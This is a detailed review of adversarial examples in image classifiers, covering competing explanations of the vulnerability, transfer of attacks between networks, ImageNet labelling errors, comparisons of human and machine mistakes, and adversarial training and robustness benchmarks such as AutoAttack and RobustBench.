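According to a theorem in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a very small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated these volumes for pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food and computer-generated images. The volumes shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose, so these classes meet the condition and the formula above gives no useful guarantee for them. Yet attacks became easier. For a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks on the seed pictures, the change needed to mislead it on 90 per cent of the images it had labelled correctly fell from about 4 levels per pixel value at 64 by 64 pixels to about 1.7 levels at 400 by 400. The researchers do not settle the cause. The linear explanation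 would also account for the trend, since every extra pixel adds another small effect.

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) point out that people seem to classify images robustly with few errors. This suggests that proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable rest on assumptions that do not fit real images. The changes that mislead networks seldom trouble people, although researchers have not tested people as severely because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain. Bubeck and colleagues also note that the spheres task can be solved easily and robustly by measuring how far each point is from the centre. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that solves this task almost perfectly.

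Geometry explains how rare errors can lie close to most images, but even for handwritten digits it doesn't explain why trained networks' errors lie as close as they do. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 per cent of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a slightly lower error rate, the average distance was 1.3.

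Bubeck and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier may exist but be too hard to compute. They constructed a task that a simple program learns easily, and in which a few examples contain enough information to find a robust solution. They proved that a broad family of learning methods, including the usual form of gradient descent, cannot find that solution in a reasonable time. The task is artificial, so the proof shows that this obstacle can occur but doesn't establish whether it affects photographs.

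### Patterns that people do not perceive

Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, including visible shortcuts such as grass behind a cow. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs also contain predictive patterns too faint or strange for people to notice. They call a feature useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the most harmful change within a budget. For two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f whose average is zero, the conditions are:

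useful: average of y · f(x) is above 0

robust: average of the lowest y · f(x + δ), over all permitted changes δ, is above 0

A non-robust feature helps a classifier label images, but small deliberate changes to an image can make the feature misleading. Suppose a faint texture has an average strength of +1 level in photographs of cats and −1 level in photographs of dogs. The texture helps to tell them apart, but an attacker who may change each pixel value by four levels can turn a cat's +1 into −3, while a person would still see the same cat.

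To test whether networks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained some on images that looked mislabelled. For example, they might take a photograph of a dog, change it slightly so that an ordinary classifier returned "cat", and label it "cat". They altered the whole training set this way, trained a new network on it from scratch, and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. In one version they chose each new label at random. In the other, every class had a fixed replacement, so all dogs might become "cat" and all cats "ship". Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

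| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed replacement labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The networks had learned to recognise real cats from pictures that mostly showed other things, so the small changes must have contained something that also occurs in photographs of cats. The fixed replacements are the harder test because the visible objects in those pictures were consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned only from those objects would have mislabelled nearly every ordinary photograph.

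In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to preserve mainly the features used by a network that resisted attacks. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way classified normal photographs accurately and was also fairly resistant to attack. This is evidence that the weakness comes partly from the training images, not only from the network or the training method.

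Other researchers published replies later in 2019. Gabriel Goh found that when the new labels were random, some visible evidence for them leaked into the altered pictures and accounted for a small part of the accuracy. This does not explain the result with fixed replacements, where relying on the visible evidence would lead to wrong answers. Preetum Nakkiran's reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, poses a larger difficulty because Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that misled a network but taught nothing useful to a new network trained on them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and say that their results do not rule out other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs" and argues that the theory of non-robust features does not cover them.

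### More features than dimensions

According to the newest of the four explanations, a network may have to represent thousands of features, such as handles, wheels and kinds of fur, in a list of only a few hundred numbers. If each feature had its own direction at right angles to all the others, there could be no more features than numbers. Networks can represent more features by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap normally does little harm because any one photograph contains only a few of the features.

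The smallest case has three labels and an embedding of two numbers. The class vectors can point 120 degrees apart:

mug = (1, 0), bowl = (−0.5, 0.87), bucket = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of "mug" and "bowl" is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other two pairs give the same result. One unit of evidence for a mug therefore raises the "mug" logit by 1 and lowers each of the others by 0.5. This effect on the other logits is called interference. It is harmless here because it affects both of them equally, so the label with the most evidence still has the highest logit.

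With six labels spaced 60 degrees apart, the interference becomes uneven. It is 0.5 between neighbours, −0.5 between labels 120 degrees apart and −1 between opposites. Suppose "mug" is at 0 degrees, "bowl" at 60, "bucket" at 120 and "lamp" at 180, and a picture contains 1.0 units of evidence for a mug and 0.8 for a bowl. The logits are 1.4 for "mug" and 1.3 for "bowl". An attacker now adds 0.1 units of evidence for a bucket and 0.1 for a lamp:

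mug: 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 1.25

bowl: 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 1.30

The classifier returns "bowl", although the picture still contains more evidence for a mug and the attacker added none for a bowl.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this mechanism in small artificial networks. Each input contained numbers that counted as evidence for particular classes, and the correct label was the class with the largest total. The networks had to compress this information into a narrow layer, for example 30 classes into 10 numbers. The researchers calculated the most effective attack from the class vectors and compared it with the changes that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 numbers, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared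 with about zero for random directions.

These networks were linear, so the gradient points almost in the calculated direction whether or not the features overlap, which makes the match less surprising. Removing the compression was a better test. When the narrow layer had as many numbers as there were classes, the networks gave each class its own direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without also changing the correct label.

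In vision transformers trained on photographs, the result depended on how tightly the researchers compressed the embedding. They used the class vectors to predict how an attack would change the scores of labels other than the original and the target. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for instance, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when CIFAR-10's ten classes were compressed into two numbers, but only 0.16 with ten numbers. The tightest compression also reduced ordinary accuracy from 89.3 to 58.7 per cent, so the explanation fits best in networks that few people would use. Ordinary vision transformers are also easy to attack, so something else, or interference in earlier layers, must contribute. Stevinson and colleagues therefore describe superposition as sufficient to cause the weakness but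 not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main reason small changes have such large effects. In toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 numbers, more superposition made attacks more effective. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They then examined versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths.

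Nobody can count the features in a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct another network's internal activity from a small number of active features. The reconstruction should be more accurate when fewer features overlap, and it was for the versions that were more resistant to attack. Attacks also activated many more features. In the last stage, an average of 126 features were active for ordinary images and 351 for images altered by projected gradient descent.

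Gorton and Lewis could observe how changing a real network's robustness appeared to affect superposition, but they had no way to test the reverse. A network that learns to ignore fragile patterns would have fewer features to store, so its robustness could come from ignoring those patterns, with reduced interference as a side effect.

### Why the same image can mislead different networks

Three of the explanations attribute transfer to similarities between networks, but they differ on which similarity matters. The geometric argument cannot explain transfer by itself, because it shows that every classifier of a certain kind has errors near most images, but not that two classifiers have the same errors.

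| Explanation | Condition for transfer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Near-linearity | The networks have learned similar weights | When two networks both mislabelled an altered digit, they often chose the same wrong label |
| Geometry | None given | None for transfer |
| Non-robust features | The networks use the same faint patterns | Designs that learned more from "mislabelled" images were also misled more often |
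| Superposition | The networks arrange their features in similar ways | Transfer rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the arrangements became more alike |

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble one underlying linear classifier. They altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave the same images to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, they gave the same label 84.6 per cent of the time. An RBF network matched the deep network's wrong label in 54.3 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. The lower figure fits the explanation because an RBF network is less linear. But it is still well above the 11 per cent or so expected by chance if all nine wrong digits were equally likely, so even very different kinds of network shared many mistakes.

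Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to patterns in the photographs that any network may learn. They used a ResNet-50 to make a set of apparently mislabelled images, then trained five other network designs on it. The designs that became most accurate on normal photographs after this training were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples misled most often after ordinary training. Nakkiran's adversarial examples also fit this explanation, because they did not transfer and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

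In the superposition experiments, Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on the same kind of data from different random starting weights. When the inputs for different classes varied independently, each network arranged its class vectors differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33 per cent transferred. Correlations across all the classes made the arrangements nearly identical, and 98 per cent transferred. So two networks can use the same evidence and still be vulnerable to different attacks, at least in this artificial task. Photographs contain many correlations, since cats resemble dogs more than trucks, and the vision transformers did develop similar arrangements from different starting weights.

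### Which explanations are compatible?

Near-linearity explains how small effects can add up, and superposition suggests which directions they add up in, so the two explanations fit together. Both are also compatible with the weaker geometric claim, that even rare errors can lie close to most images in a space with many dimensions. The stronger geometric claim, that no classifier could avoid the problem, conflicts with human vision and lacks support from measurements of real images.

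The explanations based on non-robust features and superposition are harder to reconcile because they differ on what a successful change contains. According to Ilyas and colleagues, it contains evidence for the wrong label that is real but invisible to people. If interference from superposition is the cause, the change may contain only traces of unrelated features that also affect the network's choice of label. The accuracy of networks trained on "mislabelled" images supports the first view for at least some attacks, while Nakkiran's examples show that others contain nothing useful. Gorton and Lewis propose that the traces are pieces of useful features, which would explain why a new network can learn from them, but they did not test this. A test would require varying superposition throughout a full-sized network without changing its training images, and Stevinson and colleagues directly controlled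 superposition only at a point just before the final layer.

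## Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

Adding a faint pattern to a photo of a cat can make a classifier label it a dog, while people still see a cat. Mistakes on ordinary photos are harder to compare, because people make them too, and a person and a machine can be equally accurate but get different pictures wrong. Researchers also have to establish which answers are mistakes, because a test marks a correct answer as wrong when the picture's label is wrong or incomplete.

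### When is a mistake a mistake?

Each ImageNet photograph has one official label, even when it shows objects from several of the listed classes. In one picture, a groom and a gown are in the foreground, but the label is "picket fence". *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that in nearly a third of such photographs, the label did not name the object that people were most likely to consider the main one. Classifiers still returned the official label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random, so they had apparently learned some of the patterns in how the collection was labelled.

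In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) accepted every label that fits a photograph. Three of the researchers reviewed 182,597 different answers that 72 models had given for about 40,000 photographs. They found more than one correct label for 18.2 per cent of ImageNet's validation images. Accepting any correct label raised the models' scores by a median of 8.9 percentage points.

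Five of the researchers then took the test. The often-quoted human error rate of about 5 per cent had come from one person, who labelled 1,500 images with five guesses for each. The five researchers practised on other ImageNet photographs, wrote a 400-page guide to the classes, and could look at 100 example pictures of each class while labelling. They labelled 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, the newer collection made by repeating the original procedure, and spent a median of 26 seconds on each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The "objects" columns leave out animals and other organisms.

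| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet objects | ImageNetV2 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person overall | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| Best person on objects | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Best model | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |

Each person's overall accuracy differed by at most one point between the two collections, while the models lost about 5 to 8 points on the newer one, ImageNetV2. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the models' drop to photographs with several valid labels, which are more common in ImageNetV2. But Shankar and colleagues had already accepted all the valid labels they found. Accepting them may explain why the drop was smaller than the usual 11 points or so, but multiple labels do not explain why models still lost accuracy and people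 did not.

The hardest pictures for people were also mostly different from the hardest pictures for machines. All five people missed the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27, of which 19 showed objects, such as a cup and a nail. Only two photographs, both of dogs, were on both lists. Two random lists of these lengths would share about 0.1 photographs on average, so a few pictures are probably hard for both people and machines.

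Models have since caught up with these people in overall accuracy. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a vision transformer with three billion weights had made on 20,000 of the relabelled photographs. A panel of five decided that 298 of them, or 44 per cent, were correct, unclear or the fault of the label. For instance, the model had answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel whose label was "dough". The review raised the model's accuracy from 96.3 to 97.9 per cent. The best person's score rose only from 97.3 to 97.4. On the 1,000 ImageNet photographs that this person had labelled, the corrected scores were:

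| | All classes | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 97.8 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| Greedy Soups, a second model | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Best person | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |

The person's lead over Greedy Soups on objects is about one photograph. The panel reviewed only answers that didn't match the old labels, so the review could raise the transformer's score but not lower it. The panel would have missed any case where the model repeated a wrong label.

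The panel judged that 155 of the remaining 378 mistakes would be obviously wrong to anyone who knew the classes, such as labelling some pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". In most of the 378, the model confused similar things, but about 14 per cent seemed to depend on misleading cues. In one case the model called an upright hammer a shovel, and all ten of the most similar training pictures showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

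In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) extended the partial relabelling by Kisel and colleagues, described earlier, to all 50,000 validation images. Seven trained annotators marked the objects that stand out at first sight. They found that about 12 per cent of the official labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8 per cent of photographs that show nothing from the list. A third of the photographs have more than one correct label.

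How much the new labels change a model's score depends on how the model was trained. GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent, but EVA-02, a leading classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, gained only 0.05 points and stayed near 91.4 per cent. On 2,763 photographs that had a single correct label and a wrong official one, GPT-5.4 gave the correct label for 46 per cent and EVA-02 for only 36 per cent, although EVA-02 is far more accurate overall. Classifiers trained on ImageNet therefore seem to learn some of its labelling errors. The new labels may also be biased, because the annotators could see other models' suggestions while they worked.

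Wrong labels are especially common among the images that are hardest for models. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found 1,892 validation images for which none of the 66 classifiers tested gave the official label. By the new labels, 61 per cent of these images had a wrong official label, compared with 11.1 per cent of all images. These figures imply that all 66 classifiers missed the official label on about 21 per cent of the wrongly labelled images but only 1.6 per cent of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11 per cent of the 1,892 images showed the kind of error a test is meant to find, where no classifier could name the object in a correctly labelled picture of a single object.

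Tests built from a classifier's failures can contain many wrong labels. In ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that CLIP had failed on, 32 per cent of the photographs taken from ImageNet have no correct label. ImageNet-A also started from a classifier's failures, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects. Guo estimates that about 10 per cent of its labels are wrong, no higher a share than in ImageNet.

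### Measuring whether mistakes coincide

Once the labels are sound, researchers can check whether two observers fail on the same pictures. The raw rate of agreement is misleading. Two observers who are each right 95 per cent of the time agree on at least 90 per cent of the pictures, even if they never make a mistake on the same one. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences. They called the result error consistency:

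κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For two observers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, that is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 76 of 100 pictures, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. They both mislabel eight pictures, compared with the four expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means they make mistakes on exactly the same pictures, 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a negative value means less.

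A difference in accuracy limits how high kappa can go. If one observer is right 95 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, they must disagree on at least 15 per cent of the pictures, so kappa cannot exceed 0.35. Mixing easy and hard pictures can raise kappa artificially. Suppose two observers are each right on 95 per cent of the easy half of a test and 45 per cent of the hard half, and their mistakes within each half are unrelated. Over the whole test, kappa is still about 0.30, only because both do worse on the hard half. Kappa also ignores which wrong label each observer chose, so calling a cat a dog and calling it a car count as the same mistake.

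### Fewer mistakes, but different ones

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann measured error consistency among 16 convolutional networks and ten people who had seen the same line drawings, silhouettes and pictures with conflicting shape and texture cues. The networks' mistakes overlapped with one another even more than the people's did. But error consistency between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the pictures with conflicting cues. This near absence of overlap beyond chance is evidence that networks and people recognised objects in different ways, although a large overlap would not have proved that they recognised them in the same way.

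In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches and noisy photographs. The people gave 85,120 answers in total, and saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that limited further processing. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but they still got different pictures wrong than people did. Models trained on more images often made mistakes closer to people's.

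*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) added margins of error to those results. People clearly agreed more with one another than with the models, but the models' margins overlapped, so it was unclear which model was most like people. Li and colleagues measured error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people on the distortions designed to be rare on the web, such as mosaics and stickers.

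Comparisons like these are hard to interpret if they mix mild and severe distortions. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed 14 of the 17 sets after ranking every level of every distortion by its effect on people. They converted each human accuracy a into log odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), and computed:

difficulty score = (mean log odds, altered − mean log odds, unaltered) / standard deviation, unaltered

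On unaltered pictures, the mean log odds of a correct answer were about 2.14, an accuracy of 89 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A blur that lowered accuracy to 70 per cent would reduce the log odds to 0.85, about 4.6 standard deviations below the mean, and so would score about −4.6. Any noise that lowered accuracy by the same amount would get the same score. The scores fell into four bands. Xu and colleagues left the hardest band out of the comparison with models because people were only guessing in it.

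Researchers tested 31 models on the moderately difficult and very difficult pictures. To rank the models, they averaged error consistency with a second measure, which checks whether two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. They then divided each result by the corresponding figure for pairs of people.

Image-text models such as CLIP were the most consistently close to people in the mistakes they made. On moderately difficult pictures, convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate. On very difficult pictures, the transformers were about as close to people as the image-text models, while the convolutional networks fell behind, with error consistency near zero under heavy blur and noise. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other at either level of difficulty.

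The image-text models' lead can't yet be credited to language, because they were trained on far more images than the convolutional networks, trained only on ImageNet. Only four people judged each level of distortion. Xu and colleagues also counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, as a transformer, and they didn't test any multimodal models that answer in sentences, which are the systems most people now use.

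A more accurate model isn't necessarily more like people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found that the models that named objects in silhouette correctly most often were not always the ones that gave the usual human answer most often. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that models more accurate than people still made different mistakes from them. Such differences can be useful. In the same study, a simple method for combining human and machine answers did better than people alone, a machine alone or a team of machines.

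### Pictures built to divide the models

Two classifiers can label most photographs the same way and still place the boundary between "lion" and "race car" differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for pictures that reveal such differences. They used four classifiers with adversarial training, which makes a model harder to mislead with small changes to an image. Earlier studies had suggested that this training also makes models more like human vision.

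For each picture, they took two classifiers and gave each a different target label. A program then adjusted the inputs of an image generator to find a picture x that both classifiers labelled as intended:

maximise ln p₁(lion | x) + ln p₂(race car | x)

The sum approaches its maximum of zero only if the first classifier assigns a probability near 1 to "lion" and the second does the same for "race car". The search used eight labels and every pair of the four classifiers, and it produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people took part in the study. Ten of them judged each picture, choosing between its two labels without a time limit.

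On the pictures that targeted it, each classifier predicted individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted those choices 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed.

The chance-level result is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it looks. The two classifiers behind each picture always give opposite answers, so every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. Each classifier was the target of the same number of pictures, so the average for the four had to be 50 per cent, however closely they resembled people. One classifier could still have scored high if others scored low. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgements followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5 to 87.9 per cent. The experiment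 therefore shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the others, but not that they would agree with people only half the time on other pictures.

The search also targeted the machines' weaknesses and not people's. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes how a one-sided choice of pictures affected an earlier experiment. Researchers had cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. The last small step lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points on average, but machine vision programs' accuracy by only 14. This seemed to show that people relied on features the machines did not use. When the crops were instead based on a network's failures, the network's accuracy fell by a fairly large amount and people's fell by a small amount.

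For a fairer comparison, Reznik and colleagues tested their pictures on 17 other attack-resistant classifiers that had not been used to make them. These classifiers agreed with individual people on 67.3 per cent of choices on average, while people agreed with one another on 81.3 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The classifiers that best resisted attacks agreed with people no more than the rest did. Even this comparison may exaggerate the gap between people and machines on everyday pictures, because pictures that mislead one network often mislead similar ones.

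### Do adversarial images affect people?

In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered images with patterns that misled several networks at once, then showed the images to people for less than a tenth of a second. The viewers had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", and the patterns made them choose the wrong one more often. The same patterns had less effect when added upside down, so visual noise alone did not explain the errors.

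In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. People picked the machine's label more often than chance. However, many of the images were abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, and guessing what a machine would call a pattern is different from misperceiving a familiar object. In 2020 Marin Dujmović and colleagues re-examined this agreement and found it weaker and more variable, depending on the images and the labels people could choose from.

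The clearest evidence that altered images affect people without time pressure comes from a 2023 study by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels out of 255. This is a slight preference in a forced choice, and people would still give the object its usual name, whereas a network can mislabel it after a change of similar size.

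People and networks therefore seem to share some sensitivities, but the effects on people are much weaker. Reznik and colleagues mention similar evidence that images optimised to control the responses of attack-resistant networks also affected human judgements and activity in monkeys' brains. They also note the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person may have their own weak points, which would stay hidden because researchers have no practical way to search for them.

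### How long people need to look

The viewing-time trials described earlier, which David Mayo led at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also compared people and machines on hard pictures. People chose from 50 names after each picture. According to MIT, CLIP models moved towards more human-like recognition on this test, and networks processed the pictures that people found hard differently from the easy ones. Easy pictures tended to be more typical of their class, but the researchers could not fully explain what makes a picture hard. Simon Kornblith of the AI company Anthropic, who was not involved, said that the hard pictures were usually much harder for machines too, but that the best systems were only a bit worse than people.

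Shankar and colleagues found a similar pattern without limiting the viewing time. People took a median of a minute or less to label about three quarters of the photographs. On these, the best model's accuracy was 96.2 per cent for ImageNet, compared with 95.5 per cent on the full set, and 92.3 per cent for ImageNetV2, compared with 89.6 per cent. Pictures that are hard for people tend to be somewhat harder for machines too, though the two often fail on different pictures.

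How machines compare with people also depends on the task. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), 25 people viewed 600 ObjectNet photographs of household objects from ten categories. They were 92 per cent accurate after viewing a photograph for 200 milliseconds and 86 per cent accurate after 50. CoCa, an image-text model, and one vision transformer about matched the 200-millisecond result, but they had only the same ten categories to choose from, and the transformer had received extra training on them. People stayed about as accurate when they had to name the objects freely, while the machines' accuracy fell without such training.

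### Why might the mistakes differ?

People and machines may make different mistakes partly because people learn from objects in motion, while most classifiers learn from separate photographs. A child who turns a mug in her hands sees it from many angles and in changing light, and the continuous movement shows her that all these views belong to one object. Learning from photographs could explain why classifiers have trouble with unusual poses, but the evidence from the error comparisons is indirect. In the 2021 tests by Geirhos and colleagues, more training images often brought a model's mistakes closer to people's, which suggests that experience matters, but those images were still photographs. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) calls for better learning algorithms as well.

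People can also spend longer on a difficult picture, which helped them with turned objects in the study described earlier. Extra time cannot be the whole explanation, because people and models made different mistakes even when people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops loosely modelled on the brain's visual areas, in their 2020 study. Its mistakes were no more human-like than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, so adding loops is not enough, at least in this form.

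Another difference is that a classifier is trained only to choose among the labels on its list, while people also use sight to grasp things, avoid them and predict what they will do. Changing the training goal has had mixed results. In the 2021 tests, eight networks trained on unlabelled images handled distortions much as ordinary classifiers did. Image-text models came closer to people in the tests by Xu and colleagues, but this may be because the models had larger training sets. Some researchers train models directly on human judgements of similarity.

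A more drastic change is to use an image generator as the classifier. Such a model has to learn what whole pictures of a lion look like, not just what distinguishes lions from the other labels. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Priyank Jaini and colleagues in which generators used this way relied more on shape than on texture, as people do, and made mistakes that corresponded strongly to human ones. No one has yet tested whether they would also place the boundaries between ImageNet's classes where people do.

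## What makes mislabelling rarer, and at what cost?

Engineers use different remedies for different causes of mislabelling. Adversarial training makes a network less likely to mislabel images that have been deliberately changed in small ways, while larger models and more varied training images help mainly with new poses, styles and weather. Training on human judgements can improve an embedding that groups objects in ways people would not, and a classifier can be set to give no label when a picture shows nothing on its list. Each remedy reduces accuracy, requires more computation or leaves some images unlabelled, and fixing one kind of mistake can make another more common.

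### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, a program attacks the network while it learns and trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in a paper published in 2018, wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for all the weights of the network f, δ is the change to image x, y is the correct label and L is the loss. In the maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The minimization is ordinary training on the images the attacker has produced. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so the program approximates it, usually with projected gradient descent.

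In a linear classifier with two labels, the maximum is easy to calculate. The worst change reduces the correct label's lead by a fixed amount:

lead after attack = lead before attack − ε · Σ |wᵢ|

where wᵢ is the difference between the two labels' weights for pixel value i. Suppose that one value behaves like the faint texture described earlier, which averaged +1 level in photographs of cats and −1 in photographs of dogs. With a budget of four levels, each unit of weight on that value adds 1 to the lead and lets the attacker take away 4, so training pushes the weight towards zero. A value that differs from the average by 20 levels still contributes 16 after the attack and keeps its weight. This also suggests why protection costs accuracy. The faint difference was real evidence, and a classifier that ignores it makes more mistakes on unaltered photographs.

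The other drawback is the extra computation. Running a ten-step attack on every training image means each round of training takes about nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

### Defences that only blocked the test

Many other defences seemed to work until someone attacked them more carefully. A common fault was gradient masking, in which the defence hides the gradient from the attacker but leaves the errors in place. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A value of 102 becomes 96, as do values very close to it, so the gradient is zero and can't guide an attack. But if the attacker raises the value by 4 levels, to 106, it becomes 112, so the defence has enlarged the change to 16 levels.

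*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes other ways to hide a gradient, such as adding random steps or letting the gradient shrink almost to nothing. It reports that attacks designed for these defences defeated all of them. Gradient masking can also occur without the usual warning signs. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks that kept 80 to 90 per cent accuracy under a standard attack, even though other attacks could break them completely.

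Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make such mistakes less likely. It combines four attacks and has no settings for the researcher to choose. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, and a third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square areas and keeps those that help. It doesn't use gradients, so hiding them does not stop it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks.

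AutoAttack became the standard test largely through RobustBench, a public ranking that also records a lower score when a stronger attack produces one. Four published defences on its CIFAR-10 list have a robust accuracy below 2 per cent. Another scored 18.50 per cent under AutoAttack, but running two of its component attacks for longer reduced that to 7.40 per cent.

### The current scores

The table shows results from RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, in per cent.

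| Classifier | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Lowest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |

MeanSparse takes the network from Bartoldson and colleagues and adds a step that removes small variations in its features. The record of about 75 per cent that some people quote is its AutoAttack score. Its accuracy fell to 73.10 per cent under a later attack, which replaced the added step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The best result that has held up is therefore 73.71 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, RobustBench also gives MeanSparse a lower score under the stronger attack, 42.25 per cent compared with 44.78 under AutoAttack. The newest entries on the CIFAR-10 list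 date from 2024, so the list may lag behind the field.

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the top RobustBench entry is again a MeanSparse network, which correctly labels 78.80 per cent of unaltered photographs and 62.12 per cent under AutoAttack. Its scores on the other two lists are a reason to treat the AutoAttack figure with caution. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported better results for a network outside the ranking, with 83.9 per cent on unaltered photographs and 71.0 per cent under AutoAttack. They trained this network, a vision transformer with about a billion weights, on more than a billion web images.

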